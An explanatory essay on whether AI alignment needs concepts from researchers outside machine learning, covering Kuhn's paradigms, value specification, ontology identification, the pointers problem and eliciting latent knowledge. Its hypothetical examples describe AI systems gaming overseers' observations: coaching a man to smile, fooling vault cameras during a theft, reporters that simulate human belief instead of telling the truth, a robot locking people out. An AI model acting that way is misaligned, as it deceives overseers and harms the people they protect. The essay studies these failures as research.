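# Does AI alignment need new paradigms from researchers outside machine learning?

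## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system pursue what its designers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Much of the practical work on it happens within machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. Some researchers think machine learning is the wrong place to look for the hardest answers. They think the field lacks some basic concepts, that people with a machine-learning background are unlikely to supply them, and that alignment should therefore recruit physicists, mathematicians, philosophers and generalists (people hired for broad ability rather than for expertise in a particular discipline).

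Versions of this view are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), an online discussion about what mathematicians should do as AI takes over parts of their work, one participant recalled that around 2012 to 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, presented alignment as more of a mathematics problem than a programming problem. Funding has grown since then. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 to pursue alignment with a heavy emphasis on theory, wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. It later announced a $108 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, with another $52 million depending on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

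### From predicting text to alignment

A language model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers with arbitrary starting values. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run vast amounts of text through it, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If p is the probability the model gave that token, training reduces the average of −log p, a penalty that is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p approaches 0. The resulting model can continue almost any text, pleasant or vile, but does not reliably follow instructions.

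Further training turns the language model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. Training then adjusts the language model's numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. Often another AI model compares the answers instead of people, following written guidelines.

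Feedback of this sort can only be as good as the judge, which makes alignment harder than making a pleasant chatbot. In an October 2025 keynote, Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, broadly defined alignment as AI systems doing what humans want. Irving and Edmund Lau, who wrote up the talk as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, immediately add that this leaves open questions such as which humans, and what "want" means. It also leaves open how anyone would know. Developers can watch a model in training and in tests, but they need to know how it will behave on long tasks in the world, perhaps tasks at which it is better than any person who could check it. The founders of Resolution say they aim to find principled reasons to expect good behaviour to carry over from the watched situations to the unwatched ones.

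### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm

The term "paradigm" in this debate comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used it for a concrete scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks* or Franklin's work on electricity, that is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Kuhn called research that builds on such an achievement normal science. He compared it to solving puzzles because, like someone doing a crossword, researchers can assume that an answer exists and that familiar methods will probably reach it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the achievement serves as a model for later work by suggesting new puzzles and ways to attack them, and by setting the standard for judging solutions.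 When some puzzles go unsolved for so long that they undermine normal science, researchers may lose confidence in their paradigm and adopt a rival, which Kuhn called a scientific revolution.

Before a field has any such achievement, it is in what Kuhn called the pre-paradigm period; alignment researchers say "pre-paradigmatic". Kuhn's best-known case is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. One group of experimenters took attraction and the charge produced by rubbing as fundamental, and explained repulsion away as a sort of mechanical rebound. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally fundamental. Neither group could explain conduction well. A third group thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which explained conduction, but they had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. All three groups ran real experiments and mostly read each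 other's work, but they had no common ground to build on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fields in this state move slowly because researchers spend a great deal of effort arguing about fundamentals with other schools.

The way out in this case was the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Several believers in the fluid theory arrived at it by trying to bottle the fluid. Franklin's account of how the jar worked won over the field, although it never explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

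Kuhn's account contains support for and against recruiting outsiders. The idea that prevailed came from a school already working on electricity, and Kuhn thought pre-paradigm periods usually end this way. But he also held that facts alone never suffice to interpret a new subject, and that the missing framework may have to come from outside, perhaps from another science. He remarked, too, that the inventors of new paradigms tend to be young or new to the field.

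*Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explainer written from the standpoint of agent foundations (roughly, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are), gives the usual reasoning for applying that label to alignment. Researchers agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems, but they have no shared set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress, which is why so many of their questions are about how to define something. Researchers also disagree about what sort of problem alignment is. Irving and Lau sketch two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", a capable system will find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so alignment resembles computer security, and a partial solution is dangerous because it reassures people. In "Basinland", training tends to settle into stable regions of behaviour, the job is to start close enough to a good one, and partial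 solutions add up. Irving and Lau say that nobody yet knows which world is ours.

Other parts of alignment look more settled. For many researchers at AI companies, RLHF arguably serves as a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, since it supplies puzzles, tools and a standard of success. So "alignment needs a new paradigm" can mean that the field has no paradigm and needs a first one, in which case the electricians are the right comparison. It can also mean that machine learning has already supplied a paradigm, but an inadequate one, and the field needs a revolution. In that case, skill at the current kind of normal science may be a poor guide to who will start the revolution. Both could be true of different parts of the field, but an advocate of outsiders ought to say which part they mean.

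### The argument in five steps

Laid out in full, the case for recruiting outsiders runs as follows.

1. Certain alignment problems are unsolved, and whether advanced AI goes well depends on solving them.
2. Solving them takes new concepts, and more of the current methods will not do.
3. People trained in machine learning are unlikely to produce those concepts.
4. People from elsewhere are likelier to produce them.
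5. So the field should recruit outsiders, generalists and theorists (people who work mainly by definition, argument and proof, whatever their discipline).

The pieces come from different people, who do not always mean the same thing by them.

Premise 1 is that some unsolved problems are decisive. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, observe that every alignment technique has failure modes, which are conditions under which there is a real chance that it won't keep a system safe. Failure modes alone don't make any problem decisive, because developers can combine techniques. Suppose that three techniques each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand, but if the same conditions defeat all of them, they still fail together one time in ten. Premise 1 therefore holds only if some difficulty affects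 every technique in the combination.

Premise 2, that the missing ingredient is conceptual, has some prominent support. Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, says in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026) that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence". Irving and Lau point to public-key cryptography, which rests on the realisation that some mathematical operations are easy to perform but hard to reverse. An idea like that can make a seemingly impossible problem look routine.

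Other statements resemble premise 2 but make different claims. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, states on its website that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem before artificial general intelligence arrives. The company describes its speciality as neglected approaches, so it has an interest in the figure. A researcher could also agree with the statement because time is short, or because companies will cut corners, without thinking that any concept is missing. Resolution objects that the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to give anyone confidence before the companies train a superintelligent system. Methods might work and still not provide that confidence. The people who most plainly reject premise 2 pursue prosaic alignment, the programme of aligning AI built with today's kinds of methods without waiting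 for a new theory of intelligence.

The claim about machine-learning researchers is the harshest of the five, and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, put it most harshly in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). It can mean that their training leaves them without the right tools or habits, or that their workplaces are the problem. Resolution's founders lean towards the second version. They think that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that anyone who joins a company will find it hard to avoid being drawn into urgent work on the next model. But a physicist who joined would be drawn in just as strongly. If the workplace is the problem, the field could keep its current researchers and have them work for different employers.

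The usual argument for premise 4 is that other disciplines have tools nobody has tried on alignment. Irving and Lau estimate that alignment has received a few thousand person-years of work so far, most of it on a handful of approaches, and infer that a new approach is more likely to succeed than it would be in a mature field. They name complexity theorists, learning theorists, economists, physicists and cognitive scientists as people who might see structure that others have missed. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper, similarly argues that expectations about the safety of general AI should draw much more on what is known about intelligence in animals and humans, the only general intelligence that exists. This argument supports using knowledge from biology, which machine-learning researchers could in principle learn themselves.

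The four premises don't establish the conclusion on their own. Someone could accept them all and still doubt that recruitment would work, as one participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* does, arguing that it isn't feasible to direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter.

### How strong a conclusion

"The field should recruit outsiders" can rest on any of three beliefs, and they need very different evidence.

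The boldest claim is that the missing concepts will not arrive without outsiders. One clear case of a researcher with a conventional machine-learning background producing such a concept would count heavily against this claim.

A more moderate belief is that a given outsider is more likely than a given machine-learning researcher to produce a useful new concept. Tsimerman's remark to Be Giant that mathematicians are "extremely comfortable" building something when they don't yet know the answers is a belief of this kind. Testing it requires comparing how often people in each group succeed. A list of famous outsiders who transformed a field is weak evidence without some idea of how many outsiders tried and failed.

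The modest belief is that a sensible research portfolio includes some outsiders. This can be true even if the typical outsider is less useful than the typical machine-learning researcher. Imagine a funder with a hundred posts who thinks the average machine-learning hire is worth two physicists. The funder might still give ten posts to physicists if the last ten machine-learning hires would mostly repeat the work of the first ninety. The decision depends on the value of the next hire and on how far different people's failures overlap. Irving and Lau hold this modest belief. The Alignment Project, the £30 million funding programme behind their conference, spreads its money across many fields, and they say there is a real chance that none of the projects will succeed. OpenAI takes a similar position. It says that a healthy field needs independent teams working on conceptual, theoretical and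 "blue-sky" ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans, and that the big companies have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry. But OpenAI is arguing for independence from companies, and an independent team could consist entirely of machine-learning researchers.

### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider, in the sense used from here on, is a person whose training and earlier publications lie outside the field in question. In everyday argument the word covers at least four sorts of people:

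- Someone trained in another discipline. Daniel Murfet, a co-founder of Resolution, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment.
- Someone new to research altogether, such as a recent graduate or a generalist from business or law.
- Someone without credentials, who may have no doctorate and no institution but many years of serious work on the subject.
- A theorist inside computer science, who proves theorems about computation and may never have trained a large model.

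The reasons for expecting new concepts from these people have little in common. Mathematicians bring tools, while newcomers, who lack those tools, may have fewer bad habits. We can infer something about a person's route into the field from their lack of credentials, but little about how they think. Theorists in computer science use different methods from most machine-learning researchers but share a department with them, so they are outsiders only on a generous reading. For example, the theoretical work of Irving, Resolution's other senior scientist, includes a proposal for having AI systems debate each other under human supervision, but he also worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind and helped to establish RLHF. The precedents that Irving and Lau cite for sudden conceptual progress also come from theoretical computer science, so they are better evidence for hiring theorists than for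 hiring physicists.

Even a researcher who clearly came from another discipline can become hard to classify after a few years. Suppose a physicist finishes a doctorate on black holes, publishes on them for a while, and then takes a job at an AI company. Five years later, after several papers on neural networks, she proposes a new way of thinking about a model's goals, and it catches on. She is an outsider judged by her doctorate but an insider judged by her job or her last five years of publications, so each side of the debate could claim her as an example without misstating any facts. Under the definition above, she was an outsider to machine learning when she took the job but no longer one when she made the proposal. If the field in question is alignment, and her earlier papers had nothing to do with it, she may still be an outsider, but then so is every machine-learning engineer who takes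 up alignment for the first time.

Tsimerman is a real example of the same difficulty, on a much shorter timescale. Nichols reported in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) that at the end of July 2026 Tsimerman was about to join OpenAI, having concluded that the best place to work on AI safety was inside a machine-learning lab. Six weeks later Be Giant reported that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which has no tie to any company. A study that classified researchers by discipline would count him as an outsider throughout, but one that classified them by employer might classify him differently in August and October. A study that excluded anyone who had already published on AI risk would leave him out, because in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways AI could kill nearly everyone.

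## Two problems said to need new concepts: specifying values and matching ontologies

People who think alignment lacks basic concepts have pointed to two problems since well before ChatGPT. Value specification is the problem of stating or conveying to a system what it should aim at. Ontology identification is the problem of finding, in the system's own model of the world, the things that human concepts refer to. An ontology here is the set of things that a model of the world contains, such as atoms, people or prices. Machine learning has advanced enormously since researchers first described these problems, so how much of them remains unsolved is a fair test of premise 2, the claim that current methods will not be enough.

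### A goal that leaves things out

In *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes the talk in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*.

Suppose a programmer gives a robot an objective U that equals 1 if the cauldron is full when somebody checks and 0 if it isn't. The robot picks whichever plan has the highest expected U. Filling the cauldron and then stopping has a 99% chance of success, because the cauldron might leak, while pouring forever has a 99.9% chance. The robot pours forever, because U has no penalty for flooding the floor. The programmer can patch U, but each patch covers only one consequence that the programmer thought of. Subtracting 0.1 for a flood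 lowers the score for pouring forever to 0.899, so filling and stopping scores higher. But the robot then finds that locking everybody out, so that nobody can knock the cauldron over, scores 0.995.

Real search programs do this too. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), an early MIRI research agenda, describes an experiment in which a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by variation and selection) was used to design an oscillator. Its design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio to pick up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

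Soares and Fallenstein thought it hopeless to write out human intentions in full. They proposed that systems learn them from examples, much as programs learn to recognise cats without anyone defining a cat. But examples also leave gaps. If the training data label happy people "good" and suffering people "bad", the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good. A system that learned this rule might build a lot of smiling animatronics.

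### Barnett's argument and the replies

By 2023 a chatbot could explain why nobody wants a flooded workshop. Barnett argued that this should change minds about part of the problem. The argument depends on distinguishing between understanding human values, specifying them, and caring about them. A system understands human values if it could predict what people would approve of, but that may be useless to its owners, since the system could lie or say nothing. People have specified their values if they can query a function that takes any outcome and returns a verdict on it. The third question is whether the system cares about those verdicts and acts on them.

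According to Barnett, MIRI's writers always expected a very capable AI to understand human values, but thought it would be hard both to specify those values and to make an AI care about them. Soares wrote in 2016 that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. A developer could ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Barnett concluded that specifying values was proving easier than MIRI had portrayed it, but left open how hard it is to make an AI care about them.

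The best-known reply is that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values. Soares, whom Barnett quotes, says "the lion's share" of the problem is pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, rather than choosing what to point it at. MIRI held this position before GPT-4 came out. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that a system clever enough to work out its intended goal might still not pursue it. They compared such a system to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and go on using contraceptives.

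But this is a limited answer to Barnett, who had already granted the point. The 2014 agenda also supports Barnett's account of the history, since it lists formally specifying beneficial goals as a separate challenge from getting an agent to reliably pursue whatever goals it has. And besides judging outcomes, GPT-4 carried out instructions roughly as intended, so what it had learned about people's intentions was shaping its behaviour, at least on ordinary tasks.

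A better objection is that the verdicts may fail when something optimises hard against them. Imagine a planner that generates a million plans and a judge that scores them. The judge is right about 99.9% of the plans, but it wrongly scores the other thousand, all of them terrible, above any good plan. A planner that always picks the top-scoring plan will then pick a terrible one. Early discussions used the term "edge instantiation" for a related worry, that the outcome scoring highest on a written goal tends to be strange and extreme. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand much better than human judgement, and argues that MIRI's early essays implied no such standard. In one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, imagined a person who wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building and gets the wish in a horrible way, because it left out things that any ordinary person would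 have known to include.

That seems a fair reading of the essay, but it doesn't settle the engineering question. A judge as good as an ordinary person may choose well among ten plans but fail badly when choosing among a million. Researchers can test this on a modest scale by optimising plans against a model's verdicts and inspecting the ones it rates highest, as long as the inspectors can tell good plans from bad ones.

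It is also unclear which values the function should capture. One candidate is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Barnett treats it as an ideal, not a requirement for avoiding extinction. A chatbot that matches present-day opinion does not necessarily capture what people would want with more knowledge and thought. Some philosophers doubt that preferences of any kind are the right target.

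Still, Barnett's point matters for premise 2. In 2014, getting a usable statement of human values into a machine looked like a job for theorists. Much of the progress since then came from companies training larger networks on more text, and did not depend on a new concept of value. Barnett has since criticized MIRI's case more generally. In *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and complain that the AI safety community offers no standard argument for a critic to answer. They are parties to the dispute, since by their own account their critics say their work will destroy the world.

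### Diamonds in a world without atoms

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia with many pages on alignment, replaces complicated human values with a simple goal. The problem is to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given a practically unlimited computer. The amount of diamond is defined precisely as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. According to Arbital, the problem is still extremely hard.

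The first difficulty is finding the carbon in the agent's model of the world. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computer program that might be generating its observations and gives most weight to simple ones that predict well. One of those programs may contain a detailed model of the world, but the model could be in any format, so nobody can write a general rule for counting the diamonds in it. Rewarding the agent for seeing diamonds through its webcam would only encourage it to put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

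The encyclopaedia's companion entry, *ontology identification*, therefore simplifies the problem by supposing that the programmers know atomic physics but no nuclear physics, and that they restrict the agent to models in which atoms are the basic objects. Each atom has a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. In a universe where atoms were the basic objects, this would be a reasonable way to count diamonds.

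Our universe has no basic atoms. A carbon atom is a nucleus with electrons around it, and beneath those are quantum fields. If the agent moves to a better theory of physics, its new model contains no type-6 objects. The count is then zero whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another. If the programmers have made such a move impossible, the agent must explain quantum experiments using only basic atoms. The simplest such explanation is that a gigantic computer made of basic atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent. The agent therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that houses the computer and disregards ours.

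Most people would say that carbon had been six-proton nuclei all along. The entry calls this step utility rebinding, and its author knew of no candidate formula for it. The step can also involve a real choice. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and a goal written before anyone had heard of neutrons doesn't settle whether carbon-14 diamonds count. (Arbital's definition settles this only because its author already knew about neutrons.) The entry compares this choice to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees once we think of a person as a collection of brain regions and abilities, some of which chimpanzees have.

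De Blanc (2011) gave an earlier and more mathematical treatment in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which MIRI published under its former name, the Singularity Institute. Let O₀ be the agent's old ontology, and let U be a utility function that assigns a number to each state in O₀. The agent now believes in a new ontology, O₁, on which U is undefined. With a map φ from O₁ to O₀, the agent can value a new state s at U(φ(s)), but the hard part is choosing φ.

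De Blanc's criterion is that each model should be able to stand in for the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, using the old model to predict an action's effect, and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀φ should approximate T₁, where T₀ and T₁ describe the effects of an action in the old and new models, φ maps new states to old ones, and φ⁻¹ maps old states to new ones but need not be an exact inverse of φ. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and has a computer search for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

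In the worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that there are five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search matches each end to the same end of the old corridor, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It matches the new middle cell to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. This preserves the agent's goal, since the right end is still worth 1 and every other cell 0. If the agent had instead wanted to be in the old third cell, the five new cells would be worth 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so being in the middle cell would be about half as good as reaching the goal. Whether that is right depends on why the agent wanted the third cell, which the map doesn't include.

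De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. Soares and Fallenstein put the problem on MIRI's 2014 list as two questions: how to identify a goal's ontology inside a world model, and what kinds of world model make that possible. A system could run into the problem without discovering new physics. *Ontology identification* points out that an AI would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revised its theory of matter.

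### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent has to translate between its own old and new models, whereas *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) is about translating between a person's model and a machine's. The person's model M contains observed variables X, such as the light reaching her eyes, and latent variables Z, such as trees, cars and other people's moods, which she infers from X. Her utility is u(Z), and she chooses actions that maximise its expected value under M. The machine has a different model with variables W. The pointers problem is to say what it means for a function of W to correspond to a latent variable, and to find such a function f, if one exists, for each latent variable that u depends on. It makes sense to tell the machine to maximise u(f(W)) only once this is done.

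Suppose a woman wants her father, who lives in a care home, to be comfortable. She can't observe his comfort, only whether he smiles on their weekly video call. She starts out thinking he is as likely to be comfortable as not, and she believes he smiles on 90% of calls when he is comfortable and on 30% when he isn't. By Bayes' rule, a smile should raise her estimate of the probability that he is comfortable to 75%, and the lack of one should lower it to 12.5%.

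A machine can help in two ways. It can arrange better care, which would make him comfortable 80% of the time, or coach him to smile on every call, which would leave him comfortable 50% of the time. With better care, he smiles on 78% of calls, and her estimate of the chance that he is comfortable averages about 61%. With coaching, her estimate is 75% every week. A machine that maximises her estimate will therefore coach him to smile, although she wants him to be comfortable.

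Having the machine maximise his actual comfort may not fix this, because its model may have no variable for comfort. It might instead track drug doses, hours of sleep, hormone levels and muscle tension, all more accurately than she could. Some functions of those variables would rate a heavily sedated man as comfortable, and others would not. She has never had to decide whether sedation counts as comfort, so the machine can't infer from her past behaviour which function she means.

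Some latent variables match nothing, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If a machine adopts the person's model, it will make the person's mistakes, but if it keeps its own model, her utility function may not be defined there. Wentworth called this the primary conceptual barrier to alignment, and thought it applied to prosaic approaches as much as to theoretical ones. In later work on "natural latents", Wentworth looks for conditions under which two models must share a variable. Even if the machine has a variable for comfort, getting it to report the value honestly when nobody can check is a further problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

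Language may help avoid some of these difficulties. People's models of the world also differ, yet they can talk to each other about comfort, and language models learned the word from them. If capable learners tend to arrive at similar concepts, much of the matching might happen without extra work.

### Do models converge on human concepts?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which states that as models grow and improve, their internal representations converge on one that reflects the statistical structure of the world. To test it, researchers feed the same inputs to two models, record the activations (the numbers each network computes internally), and check whether inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities and runs from 0 for unrelated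 to 1 for identical. Nearest-neighbour measures check only whether each input has the same close neighbours in both models.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports results for language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using CKA, a measure of how similar models' internal representations are. Trained models had a CKA of 0.612, while untrained models with random parameters had a CKA of 0.864, so by this measure training made the models less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared text, and suggests that models represent their inputs in similar ways but reason about them differently. It compares them to mammals, whose early visual areas have a lot in common while their planning systems do not.

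However, the choice of measure seems to matter a great deal. According to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), Gröger and colleagues found limited support for the hypothesis with global measures such as CKA, but did find support with local, neighbourhood-based measures. So the 0.612 could understate agreement about which things are similar to which. That kind of agreement might be more useful for matching concepts, although two models can agree that sedation is close to comfort and still disagree about whether it counts as comfort.

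*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same sensitivity in four models. CKA showed that the three models that read text from left to right were more similar to one another than to the fourth, FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. A nearest-neighbour measure showed no such split. The study also found that topically related concepts clustered robustly in three of the four models, but true synonyms in different wording did so in only one, Mistral. We would expect this if models mostly learn which words appear together. The result counts against the hope that ontologies will match without extra work, though four models is a small sample.

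All of these studies compare models with other models, and two models could agree with each other while differing from people. A more direct test uses THINGS, a database of 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, who looked at three pictures of objects at a time and picked the one least like the other two. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes how to give a model the same task. The model converts each of the 1,854 object images into a list of numbers. For each trio, the two images with the most similar lists form a pair and the third is the odd one out. The score is the share of human choices that the model matches, over 100 random samples of 10,000 judgements, and guessing would score about a third. This measures whether similarities between everyday objects in the model match those people see, but concepts such as comfort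 and consent are harder to test this way because they are harder to show in a picture.

Researchers can also compare models with brain recordings. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), if scale and competence push models towards a true representation of the world, and brains share that representation, then larger and more competent models should match brain activity more closely. Finding such a pattern would make it more plausible that models converge on human concepts, but it would not show which part of a model corresponds to which concept.

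Perfect convergence would also leave open the philosophical question of what the networks' shared features represent. Suppose that two networks have the same internal feature, and it responds both to happy people and to convincing animatronics. It might represent only happy people, or it might represent both happy people and good imitations. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The networks may share this feature because they learned the same ambiguity from the same data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure can't by itself establish what a representation is about, and that researchers may need to study how a system uses the representation in a task. Similarity scores also come from fixed models and fixed inputs, so a high score today would not show that the match will last through further training or hard optimisation. De Blanc's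 agent, for example, had a goal that matched its model well until its physics improved.

### Which parts are conceptual

Much of value specification is now empirical. Researchers can measure how closely a model's verdicts match people's, and how quickly those verdicts go wrong when something optimises against them. Two questions are still conceptual. The first is whose values the verdicts should reflect, and after how much reflection. The second is what it takes for a trained network to have a goal rather than just represent one. Barnett thinks the complexity of human values shows only that systems must learn them, which reveals little about how hard alignment is with current methods. Soares and Fallenstein held that superintelligent systems are so dangerous that theory has to come before practice. They wanted a formal account of why a system should be expected to behave well, even if it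 had been tested extensively.

Ontology identification depends more on concepts. Experiments can test whether a particular network has a feature that tracks comfort, and whether that feature survives further training. But somebody has to decide what would count as a match, as de Blanc did before the computer could search for one. Wentworth regards that decision as the main obstacle. Anyone who expects models to converge on human concepts will think it matters less, because the right match would usually be obvious. Even if they do converge, an experiment could show that a network distinguishes carbon-14 from ordinary carbon, but not whether a carbon-14 diamond should count as a diamond.

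## Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. It concerns plain facts rather than borderline cases like carbon-14. For example, a model may know that somebody has stolen a diamond when the people relying on it can't tell. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. They deliberately set aside the complexity of human values, the nature of agency and the definition of honesty, and suspected that much of the difficulty of alignment would remain.

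### The vault and the two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI system runs the machinery. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose footage they would rate highly. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people have to judge by the footage alone. A plan that shows the camera a false image while a thief takes the diamond rates as highly as a plan that stops the thief.

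The predictor must have accounted for the false image to predict that the camera would keep showing a diamond. Its internal computation therefore contains information about the tampering that the footage doesn't show. The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that reuses this computation to answer questions in ordinary language. People train the reporter on scenes where they are sure of the answers, and hope that its answers will also be truthful for scenes they can't understand.

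This training could produce two quite different reporters. A "direct translator" finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond and reports where it is. A "human simulator" uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. Suppose there are 1,000 training scenes, and the question is always whether the diamond is in the vault.

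| Scene | Number in training | True answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put in full view | 700 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | 250 | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes an obvious photograph over the lens and takes it | 50 | No | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a perfect fake and takes it | 0 | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters get all 1,000 training scenes right, so the training data can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only on the perfect fake, which is the case that matters. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose the people labelling the scenes miss the photograph in 10 of the 50 scenes and label those "yes". The translator's answers now differ from 1% of the labels, while a simulator that reproduces the mistakes still has zero error, so training favours the simulator.

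The difference matters because the system will use the reporter to choose plans. One plan might keep the diamond in the vault with probability 0.95, while another gives it to the thief but has a 0.99 chance of convincing a viewer that it is still there. If the system ranks plans by the chance that the reporter answers "yes", they score 0.95 and 0 with the translator, but 0.95 and 0.99 with the simulator, which would lead the system to choose the theft.

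### Builder and breaker

ARC treats the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible world, including how the predictor works internally, in which that training would produce a bad reporter. If the builder can't show that this world is impossible or that the training would work in it, the proposal fails and the builder tries again.

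The early proposals improve the data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches the footage, and then label the scenes truthfully. This catches a reporter that imitates the watcher. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a better-informed watcher, who checks for every trick a human could think of. If the builder gives the people AI assistants, the breaker's reporter imitates people with assistants. It goes wrong only when a plan exploits something that even they don't understand, and no training scene contains such a plan. (ARC also held an open contest for proposals. One idea in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* starts from two worlds with identical footage and a diamond in only one of them.)

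Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for penalties on the reporter, the simplest of which is a penalty on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, whereas the translator only has to pick out a few concepts in a model the predictor has already built. Suppose it takes 1,000 units to describe the simulator and 50 to describe the translator. Since both have zero training error, the penalty favors the translator.

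The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. If it represents the vault as molecules rather than objects, the translator needs a rule for recognising a diamond among them. If it represents atoms, or the fields beneath them, the translator needs more rules. At some point the translator might take 3,000 units while the human model still takes 1,000, so the same penalty would select the simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is not very realistic and that physics has a limited number of layers, but they point out that the workings of existing networks already look complicated, so an honest translation could be long for other reasons.

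A cleverer penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes events. Suppose it simulates them in 100 steps and the thief takes the diamond at step 40. The translator can answer after step 40, but the human simulator needs the rest of the footage, because a screen the thief put in front of the camera might rip at step 90 and reveal the theft. So the builder penalises a reporter for relying on later steps, and also for doing a lot of its own computation, since otherwise it could read the first step and rederive the rest.

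This time the breaker proposes a hybrid reporter, which answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be in the vault or that a person will believe it is. In the training scenes people's beliefs are always correct, so the shortcut never causes an error, and the penalty will favour it if it ever saves a few steps. But suppose a thief rigs the camera at step 20 to show a diamond whatever happens, then takes the diamond at step 40. By step 20 the reporter can already establish that a person will believe the diamond is in the vault, so it answers "yes" and stops before the theft.

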